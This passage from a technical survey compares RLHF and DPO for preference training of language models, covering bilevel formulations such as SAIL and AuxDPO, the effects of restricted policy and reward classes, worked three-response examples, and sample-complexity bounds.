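| *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* | Finite states and actions, entropy bonus (fixed or fading) | No | Single loop | 1/ε³ (fixed), 1/ε¹⁰ (fading) |
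| *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* | PL condition on the inner loss, invertible Hessian at the chosen optimum | No | 1/ε | 1/ε², plus error from the policy class |

At ε = 0.01, 1/ε³ is a million and 1/ε² is ten thousand, but these figures leave out constants that could easily reverse the order.

A small ε means that the algorithm has nearly stopped improving the outer objective, but the policy may still be far from the one people want, and the objective may be far from its best value. With sampled comparisons, the true rewards in the three-response example have a squared gradient norm of about 0.001, so an algorithm with a stricter tolerance would move away from them. It could stop at the nearby minimum found earlier, or at a reward function that makes b extremely rare, where the gradient can be arbitrarily small.

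*On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that SAIL's loss is strongly convex near the starting policy, for log-linear policies whose features have length at most 1. Gradient descent in that region therefore heads for a single minimum. But this stronger guarantee covers only policies for which β times the distance from the starting parameters is below 0.174. Within that limit, no two responses can differ in implicit reward by more than 0.348, so the policy never predicts a preference stronger than 59 per cent. In the example, people prefer a to c 80 per cent of the time, which puts the true rewards well outside the region. A better proof could not remove this limit entirely, because the example's loss has a second low region where b disappears.

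Their remedy is a second penalty, γ KL(π_ref ‖ π), which has weight γ and reverses the order of the policies in the usual KL term. This penalty grows without limit as the policy's probability of producing something the reference produces falls to zero, so it would prevent the policy from dropping b. Wu and colleagues prove that a large enough γ makes the loss strongly convex over a bounded set of parameters. An algorithm can then come within ε of the best value using on the order of (1/ε) log(1/ε) samples, where ε is now a gap in the objective. For SAIL without the new penalty, they prove only that 1/ε² samples lead to a nearly stationary point. However, the stronger result is about the best value of the new objective, and a large γ pulls that objective's optimum towards the reference.

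Other work makes weaker assumptions but needs more samples. Saxena and Aggarwal (2026), in *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses*, study inner problems with safety or resource limits, where the optimum may jump as the reward changes. They define the outer objective by the policy that a particular training algorithm returns, whether or not it is optimal. To differentiate that policy, they replace every reward the algorithm receives with a weighted coin flip that has the same average. For example, if rewards lie between −1 and 1, a reward of 0.5 becomes +2 with probability 0.625 and −2 otherwise. The reward parameters then affect training only through the odds of the flips, and the derivative of the log-odds is easy to compute. The method needs neither a PL condition nor an inverse Hessian, but the added noise increases the number of samples required,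 and the sample bound is of order 1/ε⁸.

### Experiments on control tasks

Chakraborty and colleagues tested PARL on simulated robots from the DeepMind Control Suite and on Meta-World, a collection of robot-arm tasks. They report that, in the best case across these tasks, it needed 63 per cent fewer samples to solve a task. The main alternatives at the time were heuristic loops such as PEBBLE and SURF, which alternate between fitting the reward and training the policy.

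The AHO experiments are more recent and use larger policy networks than an exact PARL step could handle. They cover two Control Suite tasks, walking for a two-legged robot and running for a planar cheetah, with 500,000 environment steps and five random seeds for each method. AHO earned more reward than the algorithm of Gaur and colleagues on both tasks. Both methods are bilevel, so the comparison is evidence about which hypergradient estimate is better, but it doesn't test whether either method beats the ordinary loop, which ignores the hypergradient. The experiments set the temperature τ to 100. The part of the gradient that accounts for the policy's response is divided by τ, so it has a weight of one hundredth, though it is summed over all the steps of both segments. A run without that part would show how much it contributes.

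Shen and colleagues also ran simulations of RLHF, along with Stackelberg games and incentive design, to test their penalties.

### Experiments on language models

SAIL has three variants, which differ in where the additional training pairs come from. None asks people for new labels.

- SAIL-DDP keeps the responses in the dataset and lets the policy relabel them.
- SAIL-DPP generates new responses and lets the policy label those.
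- SAIL-DPR generates new responses and has a separate reward model label them.

When the policy labels a pair, it draws the winner from its own predicted probabilities, so the labels carry no new information about what people want. If the policy predicts that *a* beats *c* four times out of five, four fifths of its labels will favour *a*, and the ordinary DPO gradient on them averages zero. The remaining gradient comes from differentiating the labelling itself. Averaged over self-generated labels, the log-likelihood is minus the entropy of the policy's predictions, so maximising it makes the policy more certain.

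At the reference policy, every prediction is 50 per cent and the extra gradient is zero. Once the human labels have moved a prediction off 50 per cent, self-labelling pushes it further in the same direction. Ding and colleagues got the best results from DDP when 40 per cent of the pairs were self-labelled and the added gradient had a coefficient of 0.2. With those settings and unlimited labels, the prediction for a over c would settle at about 83 per cent instead of 80. Consistent with this pattern, DDP increased the gap between the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected responses far more than the other variants in the experiments. However, it improved the generated text least, and Ding and colleagues suspect overfitting.

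They tuned the variants on Qwen1.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, using 10,000 examples from a safety dataset. GPT-4 judged each generated response against the preferred response in the dataset. The table gives the change from offline DPO.

| Variant | Gain in win rate (%) | Extra training time (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SAIL-DDP | 3.9 | 12 |
| SAIL-DPP | 11.6 | 86 |
| SAIL-DPR | 11.4 | 189 |

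DPP takes extra time because it generates responses, and DPR must also run a reward model with 7 billion parameters. These overheads were for the small model. DPP training became unstable when new pairs made up more than 30 per cent of the mixture or the coefficient exceeded 0.4.

Ding and colleagues then applied the chosen settings to instruction-tuned versions of Phi-3 (3.8 billion parameters) and Llama-3 (8 billion). The preference data came from UltraFeedback, which has 64,000 prompts. The second measure is MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 Turbo scores answers to 80 multi-turn questions out of 10.

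| Method | Phi-3 win rate (%) | Phi-3 MT-Bench | Llama-3 win rate (%) | Llama-3 MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 31.3 | 8.26 | 34.0 | 8.10 |
| Offline DPO | 34.2 | 8.44 | 39.1 | 8.05 |
| SAIL-DDP | 40.9 | 8.15 | 36.4 | 8.08 |
| SAIL-DPP | 46.7 | 8.55 | 50.4 | 8.33 |
| SAIL-DPR | 42.3 | 8.37 | 47.2 | 8.61 |

DPP's gains in win rate are large, at 12.5 points on Phi-3 and 11.3 on Llama-3, but the MT-Bench differences are small and less consistent. Ding and colleagues conclude that all three variants beat DPO on win rate, but DDP did worse than DPO on Llama-3. They also report that DPR's responses score highest on the reward model. This is weak evidence because the same model produced DPR's training labels.

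It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the bilevel formulation, because DPR differs from offline DPO in three ways at once. It uses new responses, takes labels from a reward model, and adds the sampling-distribution term. Online DPO with the same labels would share the first two, so the informative control is a run with the same mixture of pairs and the coefficient on the added gradient set to zero. The published tables of results don't include such a run. Ding and colleagues also left iterative DPO and PPO out of the main baselines because of the compute they require.

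DPP's new pairs have no outside labels, so the ordinary gradient on them averages zero and most of the training signal from these pairs must come from the added terms. Those terms reward certainty, which tends to move the policy further from the reference in the direction the human labels first moved it. A smaller β in offline DPO would also let the policy move further, so comparing DPP with DPO across several values of β would help to show whether DPP's effect differs from that of lowering β.

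Wu and colleagues come closer to isolating a single change by comparing SAIL with and without their reverse KL penalty, on control tasks and on language models. They find that the penalty helps. Some of their runs train only a model's last layer, which matches the log-linear policies in their theory. However, both versions include the sampling-distribution term, so the evidence concerns the stability of SAIL's objective.

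The two experiments in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* are small. In one, the outer problem chooses a goal position in a grid world, and the other fine-tunes a small language model to write happy tweets. The single-loop algorithm converged to better solutions than comparable baselines. It also beat a variant with a fixed entropy bonus, as expected when the score is the unregularised objective. In RLHF the score includes the KL penalty, so the advantage over the fixed-bonus variant may not carry over.

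## The cost when the policy class is too small

DPO's derivation assumes the policy can be any distribution over responses, but a trained model can represent only the distributions in its policy class Π. If π_r is outside Π, RLHF and DPO use different criteria to select a policy from Π instead.

RLHF picks the policy with the highest J. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* shows what this means for the implicit reward. For a single prompt, let

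e_π(y₁, y₂) = [r(y₁) − r(y₂)] − [r_π(y₁) − r_π(y₂)]

be the error in the policy's implicit reward gap for a pair. Then

∇J(π, r) = −(1/(4β)) E[∇ e_π(y₁, y₂)²]

where both responses come from the current policy and the gradient ignores the policy's effect on which pairs it draws. Training on J therefore fits the reward gaps by least squares, on responses that the policy itself produces. DPO fits choice probabilities instead of gaps, and it fits them on the pairs in the dataset, however rarely the trained policy would produce those responses.

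### A class that ties two responses

Suppose the policy must give a and c the same probability. This would happen if a and c began with the same token and training could change the probabilities of the first token but not those of the second. The reward class has no such limit. The true rewards are still ln 4, ln 3 and 0, the reference is uniform and β = 1.

Because a and c share their probability equally, only their average reward, ln 2, matters to the inner problem. The best available policy returns a, b and c in proportion to 2, 3 and 2:

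π = (2/7, 3/7, 2/7)

RLHF's policy from the small class has an expected reward of 0.867, compared with 0.828 for the reference, and scores 0.847 on J. The unrestricted optimum scores 0.981, so restricting RLHF to the small class lowers its score by 0.134. A developer can get the small-class policy without knowing the true rewards, because an unrestricted reward model recovers them from unlimited labels on a–b and b–c pairs, whatever the mix of pairs.

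DPO has to fit the labels with the policy itself. Let g be the amount by which the implicit reward of b exceeds that of a and c. People prefer b to a with probability 3/7 and b to c with probability 3/4, but the policy must predict σ(g) for both. If a share w of the comparisons are a–b and the rest are b–c, the loss is smallest when

σ(g) = (3/7)w + (3/4)(1 − w)

With nine a–b pairs for every b–c pair, σ(g) is 0.461, which gives a policy of about (0.350, 0.299, 0.350). Training lowers the expected reward to 0.815. More labels would not help, because the calculation already assumes an unlimited number.

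| Ratio of a–b to b–c pairs | Probabilities of a, b, c | Expected reward | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only b–c | 0.200, 0.600, 0.200 | 0.936 | 0.788 |
| 1 to 9 | 0.220, 0.560, 0.220 | 0.920 | 0.813 |
| 7 to 8 | 0.286, 0.429, 0.286 | 0.867 | 0.847 |
| 1 to 1 | 0.291, 0.418, 0.291 | 0.863 | 0.847 |
| 7 to 2 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.828 | 0.828 |
| 9 to 1 | 0.350, 0.299, 0.350 | 0.815 | 0.812 |
| Only a–b | 0.364, 0.273, 0.364 | 0.804 | 0.795 |

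DPO matches RLHF when there are seven a–b pairs for every eight b–c pairs. With a larger share of b–c pairs, it moves further from the reference than the extra reward justifies. With more than seven a–b pairs for every two b–c pairs, it moves in the wrong direction. Adding a–c comparisons would change nothing, even though people agree most about that pair, because the policy always predicts an even split between a and c.

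RLHF with the correct reward cannot choose a policy with lower expected reward than the reference. The reference belongs to the class, so the chosen policy scores at least as high on J. The KL penalty is zero for the reference and at least zero for the chosen policy, so the chosen policy's expected reward is also at least as high.

DPO's shortfall here depends on an unusual mix of pairs. If we instead draw both responses in each pair from the uniform reference, a–b and b–c pairs are equally common, and DPO falls short of RLHF by only about 0.0002 on J.

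### DPO as a weighted projection

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, describe this behaviour for any policy class. Let n(y₁, y₂) be the number of comparisons of a pair, p* the true choice probability and p_π the policy's prediction. With unlimited labels, DPO solves

minimise Σ n(y₁, y₂) KL(p*(y₁, y₂) ‖ p_π(y₁, y₂)) over π in Π

This is a projection of the true reward onto the set of implicit rewards the class can express. If the true reward lies outside that set, the model is misspecified, meaning that its class does not contain the process that generated the data. The weights n then determine which errors remain.

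The main example from Gopalan and colleagues has three responses, y₁, y₂ and y₃, with rewards 1, 2 and 0. The policy's probabilities for them are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, and the reference policy has θ = 0. Raising θ makes y₁ more likely relative to y₃, but it also makes y₂, the best response, less likely. If most comparisons are between y₁ and y₃, DPO raises θ to fit them. Gopalan and colleagues prove that for large β the resulting policy gives y₁ a higher probability than y₂ and has a lower expected reward than the reference policy.

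The same failure occurs at β = 1. If y₁ and y₃ are compared ten times as often as each of the other two pairs, DPO settles at θ = 0.40. The probabilities of y₁, y₂ and y₃ become 0.47, 0.21 and 0.32, and the expected reward falls from 1 to about 0.90. If all three pairs are compared equally often, DPO settles at θ = −0.43 and the expected reward rises to 1.17.

DPO can also lower the expected reward when it trains on equal numbers of each pair. Suppose the reference has θ = 2 and returns y₁ 87 per cent of the time and y₂ less than 2 per cent. DPO then lowers θ to 1.57. Because y₂ is so rare, most of the probability that leaves y₁ goes to y₃, and the expected reward falls from 0.90 to 0.87. RLHF raises θ to about 2.7 and the expected reward to 0.94, even though this makes y₂, the best response, rarer still. A fall in the best response's probability therefore does not prove that training has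 failed.

In both failures, the dataset's mix of pairs differs from what the reference policy would produce. A uniform reference would produce the three pairs equally often. The reference with θ = 2 would produce mostly y₁–y₃ pairs, and DPO on those would raise θ to 2.4, as RLHF also raises it.

### How RLHF moves near the reference

There is a reason why pairs from the reference work well in these cases. When β is large, the policy stays close to the reference, and Gopalan and colleagues approximate the solution to the inner problem there. For a single prompt and policy parameters θ, with θ₀ at the reference,

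θ* ≈ θ₀ + (1/β) F⁻¹ E_ref[r(y) ∇log π_ref(y)]

F = E_ref[∇log π_ref(y) ∇log π_ref(y)ᵀ]

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much a change in the parameters changes the policy. The formula is a natural-gradient step, which measures distance by how much the policy changes instead of how much its parameters change.

It is also the formula for a weighted linear regression of the reward on the gradients ∇log π_ref(y), with the reference's probabilities as weights. So RLHF also projects the reward onto what the policy can express, but the mix of pairs in the dataset doesn't affect the weights. When people's preferences are close to even, the DPO loss on each pair is roughly quadratic in the error. If the pairs are also sampled from the reference, DPO solves nearly the same regression.

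Two reward functions lead to the same policy under this approximation if their difference δ satisfies

E_ref[δ(y) ∇log π_ref(y)] = 0

With an unrestricted policy class, only a constant δ meets this condition, but a restricted class also allows some non-constant δ. For example, when a and c must have equal probability, the condition requires only that δ(b) be the average of δ(a) and δ(c). The rewards (ln 4, ln 3, 0) and (ln 2, ln 3, ln 2) therefore both lead to the policy (2/7, 3/7, 2/7). DPO can represent only the second, which predicts that people are indifferent between a and c. Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO's implicit reward is always, to first order, the smallest of the rewards that lead to a given policy.

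### Adding variables to repair DPO

Their remedy, AuxDPO, adds an auxiliary variable δ(y) for each response to the implicit reward in the DPO loss. Training optimises the policy and the variables together, subject to the condition above. The variables can then represent the parts of the reward that the policy can't express, so fitting those parts no longer has to distort the policy.

In the tied class, AuxDPO finds

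δ = (ln 2, 0, −ln 2) and π(b)/π(a) = 3/2

The implicit reward of b exceeds that of a and c by ln(3/2). Adding δ gives the true gaps, ln(4/3) between a and b and ln 3 between b and c. The policy is (2/7, 3/7, 2/7), the same as RLHF's, and the ratio of the two kinds of pair no longer affects it as long as both occur.

The match is exact here because δ has no effect on RLHF at any policy in the class. In general, this holds only near the reference. For the class with parameter θ, AuxDPO returns θ = −0.50 at β = 1, while RLHF's optimum is about −1.0. At β = 10 the values are −0.050 and −0.053. AuxDPO moves in the right direction whatever the mix of pairs, but at β = 1 it goes only about half as far as it should. Gopalan and colleagues prove their guarantee for sufficiently large β. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) put the usual range of β for DPO at 0.03 to 0.1.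 At those values, the approximation is reliable only if the reward gaps are also small.

For a real dataset of n comparisons, AuxDPO adds 2n variables, one for each response, and replaces the condition with a penalty. A language model has far more parameters than the dataset has responses, so the gradients for the 2n responses can be linearly independent. If they are, the only δ that satisfies the condition exactly is zero, and AuxDPO becomes DPO. Any benefit over DPO then depends on how loosely the penalty enforces the condition.

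The experiments compare AuxDPO with DPO and two DPO variants, IPO and DPOP. IPO uses a squared loss instead of a logistic one, and DPOP penalises lowering the probability of preferred responses. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro, a set of questions with ten possible answers each. One set of runs used general preference data from UltraFeedback for training, and the other used part of MMLU-Pro.

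| Method | Accuracy after UltraFeedback (%) | Accuracy after MMLU-Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 25.37 | 25.37 |
| DPO | 27.06 | 46.60 |
| IPO | 31.73 | 47.17 |
| DPOP | 32.64 | 48.25 |
| AuxDPO | 39.26 | 51.95 |

A second measure is how often a model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. After training on UltraFeedback, DPO improved this accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 14 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, and AuxDPO improved it by 32 per cent. For the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, DPO reduced accuracy by 8 per cent, while AuxDPO raised it by 18 per cent. However, IPO did better than AuxDPO with Llama-3.2-1B on MMLU-Pro after training on UltraFeedback.

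These gains are large, but they don't show that AuxDPO gets closer to the RLHF policy, because the comparison doesn't include RLHF. The results are also for full fine-tuning, where the policy class is most flexible. The extra variables may help for some other reason, such as absorbing the effect of mislabelled pairs.

### Which method wins when a class is too small

RLHF does better when only the policy is restricted, and DPO does better when only the reward model is restricted. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* compares the two methods under every combination of these restrictions, assuming unlimited labels and perfect optimisation, and measures each policy by its J under the true reward.

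| Reward class contains the true reward? | Policy class contains its optimal policy? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO tie |
| Yes | No | RLHF is at least as good as DPO or online DPO, and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good as RLHF, and sometimes better |
| No | No, and the classes match | RLHF and offline DPO tie; online DPO can beat both |
| No | No, and one class is larger | Either RLHF or DPO can win |

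**Only the policy class is too small.** The paper's example uses the same one-parameter family as Gopalan's, with θ between −2 and 2. The rewards are 12, 12 and 0, the reference is uniform and β = 1. Comparisons of y₁ with y₃ push θ up, and comparisons of y₂ with y₃ push it down equally hard. DPO therefore leaves the reference unchanged, with a J of 8.0. RLHF moves to θ = 2, where y₃ occurs 12 per cent of the time instead of 33 per cent, and J is 9.9. (θ = −2 does equally well, so a small class can bring back the ties that the KL penalty rules out in an unrestricted one.)

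The uniform reference would produce the three pairs equally often, so the mix of pairs is not the problem this time. Online DPO does not help, even with PILAF, which chooses pairs so that online DPO approximately follows the gradient of J. That approximation is good only when the implicit reward is close to the true reward. In this class, the implicit reward gap between y₁ and y₃ can never exceed 2, while the true gap is 12.

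The tied example can be reversed so that only the reward class is too small. The reward model must now give a and c the same score, while the policy can be any distribution. With nine a–b pairs for every b–c pair, fitting the reward model produces the same compromise that DPO produced earlier. RLHF then returns (0.350, 0.299, 0.350), with a J of 0.812, while DPO returns the true optimum, (1/2, 3/8, 1/8), with a J of 0.981. DPO's advantage remains large when there are equal numbers of the two pairs, where RLHF scores 0.847.

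In the paper's example, the reward model gives every response the same score, so RLHF stays at the reference policy while DPO finds the optimal one. Policy optimisation cannot recover information lost in the reward model. This matters because developers often make the reward model smaller than the policy, as in the paper's example of a 6-billion-parameter reward model for a 175-billion-parameter policy.

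When the reward and policy classes are too small in the same way, RLHF and offline DPO make the same compromise, but online DPO can make a better one. In the paper's example, the rewards are 24, 12 and 0, and both classes come from the family with θ between −2 and 2. Offline DPO settles at θ = 0.76 and returns y₁ 59 per cent of the time, giving a J of 15.6. The comparisons of y₂ with y₃ keep θ low. As online DPO makes y₁ more common, these comparisons become rare and θ rises to its limit of 2. The policy then returns y₁ 87 per cent of the time, and J is 20.3. RLHF doesn't benefit in this way because it fits its reward model once, on the original pairs.

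When the policy class and the reward class are both too small and one is larger than the other, the paper proves only that either RLHF or DPO can win, and some of its examples are quite artificial. In one, the rewards are 1, 1 and 0, and the reward class contains a single function, which wrongly ranks y₁ far above y₂. RLHF beats DPO, 0.729 to 0.667, because the false preference moves the policy away from y₃. In another, a larger reward class hurts RLHF by letting it learn a reward with exaggerated gaps, so the policy moves too far, but DPO's advantage is only about 0.000005. These examples rule out a general ranking of the two methods, but they don't show how often each would win in practice.

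### How the choice of pairs sets the target

The calculations so far assume that people label each pair according to fixed preferences. Developers also build datasets by selecting a strong response as the winner and a weak one as the loser, which changes the labels as well as the mix of pairs. Pan and colleagues analyse such data through two distributions, π_w for chosen responses and π_l for rejected ones. If the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently, the unrestricted policy that minimises the DPO loss is

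π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) (π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x))^(1/β)

They present this result as one that doesn't rely on the Bradley–Terry model and conclude that DPO may end up far from RLHF when that model is false. But drawing the winner and loser independently from π_w and π_l implies the Bradley–Terry model. The odds that y₁ rather than y₂ is the winner are π_w(y₁)π_l(y₂) to π_w(y₂)π_l(y₁), which correspond to a reward of log(π_w/π_l). A reward model fitted to the same data would learn this reward, and unrestricted RLHF would return the same policy as DPO. The theorem therefore shows how data selection sets the target for both methods.

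The independence assumption usually fails when people label pairs, because they tend to choose the better response as the winner. In the three-response example, with equal numbers of each pair, the formula gives (0.558, 0.367, 0.074), but DPO returns (0.5, 0.375, 0.125).

When the policy class is small, DPO's solution depends on more than the ratio π_w/π_l. The next table gives two datasets in which the chosen and rejected responses are independent of each other. In both, the ratios for a, b and c are proportional to 4, 3 and 1, so DPO with an unrestricted class would give the same policy for each. The last two columns are for the class that ties a and c.

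| Rejected a, b, c (%) | Chosen a, b, c (%) | Probability of b | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33, 33, 33 | 50, 37.5, 12.5 | 0.375 | 0.845 |
| 60, 30, 10 | 71, 26, 3 | 0.296 | 0.813 |

Training on the first dataset raises expected reward above the reference's 0.828, and training on the second lowers it. In the second dataset, a appears more often than c among both the chosen and the rejected responses, so the tied policy gives more weight to comparisons that b usually loses.

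Pan and colleagues tested how much the quality of the chosen and rejected responses matters by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback prompts. A separate reward model ranked five responses to each prompt. When the worst response was always rejected, improving the chosen one from second-worst to best raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.8 to 36.5. When the best response was always chosen, the score stayed between 33.6 and 36.5 as the rejected one changed. In two further comparisons with identical chosen responses, widening the quality gap added 0.8 and 1.4 points.

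The data clearly matters, and in these runs the chosen responses mattered most. This does not follow from the formula alone, because its logarithm gives π_w and π_l equal weight with opposite signs. Pan and colleagues suggest that two sets of rejected responses may differ mainly where good responses are rare, which leaves the ratio almost unchanged elsewhere. The experiment can't separate the effect of a different target from the effect of a limited policy class, because changing the responses changes both.

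They also consider fixed chosen responses paired with rejected ones from the current policy. Setting π_l equal to π in the formula gives a stable point at

π(y|x) ∝ π_w(y|x)^(1/(1+β)) π_ref(y|x)^(β/(1+β))

At β = 0.1 the exponent on π_w is 10/11, so DPO comes close to copying the chosen responses, as supervised fine-tuning does. In the UltraFeedback runs, this form of online DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 35.8 for supervised fine-tuning on the same chosen responses.

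### How far language models escape the problem

A language model with billions of parameters is far more flexible than a policy with one, and it may avoid the problem completely on its training data. A dataset of n comparisons contains at most 2n responses, and if their gradients are linearly independent, small changes to the parameters can shift their implicit rewards in any combination. DPO can then fit every pair in the dataset, so how often each pair occurs matters much less.

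Eight billion parameters cannot independently set the probabilities of some 10^470 possible responses. Training on one response also changes the probability of others that the model represents similarly, much as raising y₁ lowers y₂ in the one-parameter family. For a large model, a limited policy class therefore mostly affects how preferences generalise to responses outside the dataset. Whether this does serious harm depends on the model and the data, and we can't determine it from existence proofs with three responses.

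A policy also has a harder function to learn than a reward model does. A reward model scores a finished response, but a policy must choose each token before it has written the rest. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* gives the optimal rule, in which the probability of the next token is proportional to

π_ref(token | text so far) × E_ref[exp(r(x, y)/β) | text so far, token]

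The second factor averages over every way the reference might finish the response. In the running example, suppose a and c start with "Yes" and b starts with "No". The average of exp(r) is 5/2 after "Yes" and 3 after "No", and the reference starts with "Yes" two thirds of the time. The optimal policy therefore starts with "Yes" with probability 5/8, then chooses a over c by 4 to 1. If the model can't learn the second choice, the best probability for "Yes" falls to 4/7. So a limitation late in a response changes the best choice at the start. The paper argues that this makes a policy more likely to be misspecified than a reward model of the same size.

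Developers can also shrink the policy class by freezing layers or training only a small adapter. The paper tests this with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using an existing reward model as the source of true preferences. When the first half of the policy's layers were frozen and RLHF had the true reward, RLHF did better than online DPO. Online DPO did better when the whole policy could train but the reward model could change only its last block and output layer, and also when both limits applied. These results fit the theory, though freezing layers can also make optimisation harder.

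Gopalan and colleagues vary the number of trainable layers in models of up to 8 billion parameters. AuxDPO clearly outperforms DPO when only the last block or a small adapter can change, which is when the policy class is most likely to be too small. But AuxDPO also outperforms DPO in their full fine-tuning runs, so either the policy class is still too small when the full model is trained or AuxDPO helps in some other way.

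Evidence from larger studies is harder to interpret. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* cites experiments in which RLHF beat DPO with a good reward model, and it attributes PPO's loss to DPO in the original DPO paper to a weak reward model. A weak reward model cannot fully explain that result, because PPO also lost in the film-review experiment when it had the true reward. A more direct test would keep the responses and the labelling rule fixed, change only how often each pair appears, and repeat the training with different numbers of trainable layers. If the policy class is the cause, DPO's results should depend less on the mix of pairs as more layers are trained.

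## The cost in sample size when rewards are simpler than policies

Even if the policy class contains the inner optimum, DPO may need many comparisons to find it. Suppose each response has an opening and an ending, and people care only about whether the ending is polite. Polite endings have a reward of ln 4, all others have a reward of 0, and β = 1. A reward model that can already recognise politeness has one number to learn.

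The policy has more to learn. As in the earlier example with "Yes" and "No", it must weight each opening by the average of exp(r) over the endings that the reference would write. If the reference follows an opening with a polite ending with probability p, that average is 1 + 3p, which is 1.3 when p = 0.1 and 3.7 when p = 0.9. A thousand openings can have a thousand different weights, even though the reward does not depend on the opening.

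RLHF can estimate these factors without more labels, because the reward model scores the endings that the policy generates during reinforcement learning. DPO must infer the factors from human comparisons or rely on the network to generalise from one opening to another.

The saving depends on the reward model being simpler than the policy in some way. The equivalence result for matching classes in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* holds on any dataset, however small. With a reference policy, the proof also requires the best unrestricted solutions to lie in the policy class. The paper also argues from information theory that a reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons used to fit it, and that responses sampled from the policy add none. RLHF can therefore save labels only by narrowing the search to policies that are optimal for simple rewards.

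### Bounds for linear rewards

*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) compares RLHF and DPO when the reward is a weighted sum of d_R features and the policy is log-linear in d_P features. The dataset contains n comparisons, with labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model. In the main case, the reward class contains the true reward, the policy class contains the target policy, and both methods solve their optimisation problems exactly.

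They measure how far a policy's expected reward falls below the highest possible, ignoring the KL penalty. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so this gap is at most 1. Their bounds are

RLHF: O(β KL(π_opt ‖ π_ref)) + Θ̃(√(d_R/n))

DPO: O(β KL(π_opt ‖ π_ref)) + Θ(d_P/(βn))

where π_opt is the policy with the highest expected reward. O marks an upper bound up to a constant, Θ marks a rate that they claim from above and below, and the tilde means that the formula omits logarithms. The constants also depend on coverage.

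The first term comes from the KL penalty, which keeps the trained policy closer to the reference than π_opt may be. If a prompt has a single best response, the divergence is minus the logarithm of that response's probability under the reference, so this term is larger when the reference rarely gives the best response. The second term is the error from limited data. It grows with the number of weights to estimate and shrinks with the number of comparisons.

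For a rough sense of scale, suppose there are 100 reward features, 10,000 policy features and a million comparisons, and all the constants are 1. Suppose also that the divergence is 2, as it is when the reference gives the best response 13.5 per cent of the time.

| β | Penalty term | RLHF total | DPO total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
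| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 1.02 |

Totals above 1 are uninformative because the gap can't exceed 1. Lowering β steadily improves RLHF's bound, and Nika and colleagues note that RLHF could in effect set β to zero. DPO's bound is best near β = 0.07 and gets worse below that, because its second term has β in the denominator. If β is of order √(d_P/n), that term is too, which gives it the same form as RLHF's second term. The two terms then differ only in the number of features, so in this example DPO would need 100 times as many comparisons as RLHF to make them equal.

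The β in the denominator comes from the way DPO represents rewards. If a policy's implicit reward has a small error e(y), the policy's KL divergence from the inner optimum is about Var(e)/(2β²). J falls by β times that divergence, or about Var(e)/(2β). Estimating d weights from n comparisons typically leaves a squared error of order d/n, so the drop in J is of order d/(βn). In the three-response example at β = 1, overrating c by 0.1 lowers J by about 0.0006, and overrating it by 0.2 lowers J by about 0.0024.

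This argument also applies to RLHF, with d_R in place of d_P, if the policy class contains the inner optimum for the fitted reward. It undermines Nika and colleagues' suggestion that when d_R = d_P, RLHF does better with few comparisons and DPO does better with many. With 100 features each, a million comparisons and β = 0.1, the second term is 0.01 for RLHF and 0.001 for DPO. But if the features are the same and the reference is log-linear in them, both methods return the same policy, so the tenfold difference is only in the formulas. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* likewise finds no difference in sample complexity for a linear model of this kind.

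The case for RLHF therefore depends on d_R being smaller than d_P. When a whole response counts as one action, a developer can often avoid this difference by giving the policy only the reward's features. This is harder in multi-step tasks, where a policy must also represent the value of each intermediate state. Nika and colleagues extend their bounds to multi-step tasks in which each action leads to a known next state, as adding a token to a text does. Their version of DPO for these tasks models how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, whereas a language model gives only the probability of the next token.

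They also bound the error that remains when training stops early. With gradient descent, the bound on the reward model's squared error shrinks by a factor of e about every n steps, while the bound for DPO takes about n/β steps to shrink by the same factor. At β = 0.1, DPO needs ten times as many steps for the same reduction in the bound.

### When the reward class misses the true reward

If the closest reward function in the class differs from the true one by up to ε, RLHF's bound has an extra term of 2ε, which more data cannot reduce. DPO's bound has an extra term equal to the smaller of 2ε and a term of order β KL(π_θ* ‖ π_r*), where π_θ* is the best log-linear policy and π_r* is the inner optimum for the true reward. If the policy class contains π_r*, that divergence is zero and so is DPO's extra term.

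Which of the two bounds is lower can then change as data accumulate. With the feature counts and divergence from the table, ε = 0.05 and the best β for each method, DPO's bound falls below RLHF's at about 7.4 million comparisons. By these bounds, the simpler reward model is the better choice before that point, and its fixed error matters more afterwards.

Nika and colleagues also argue that DPO's extra term vanishes if β shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, provided that the divergence stays bounded. This condition is hard to meet because π_r* also changes with β. As β falls, π_r* puts more weight on the best response, and a restricted class may contain no policy close to it. In the class that gives a and c the same probability, the best policy at small β nearly always returns b, while π_r* nearly always returns a. The extra term then approaches ln(4/3), about 0.288, instead of zero.

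### A task where DPO provably needs more data

A smaller upper bound on RLHF's error does not prove that DPO does worse, because DPO's true error could be anywhere below its own upper bound. A proof requires a single task on which DPO's error must exceed some level and RLHF's must stay below it. Nika and colleagues construct an example for DPO's lower bound, but they don't compare it with a smaller upper bound for RLHF on the same task.

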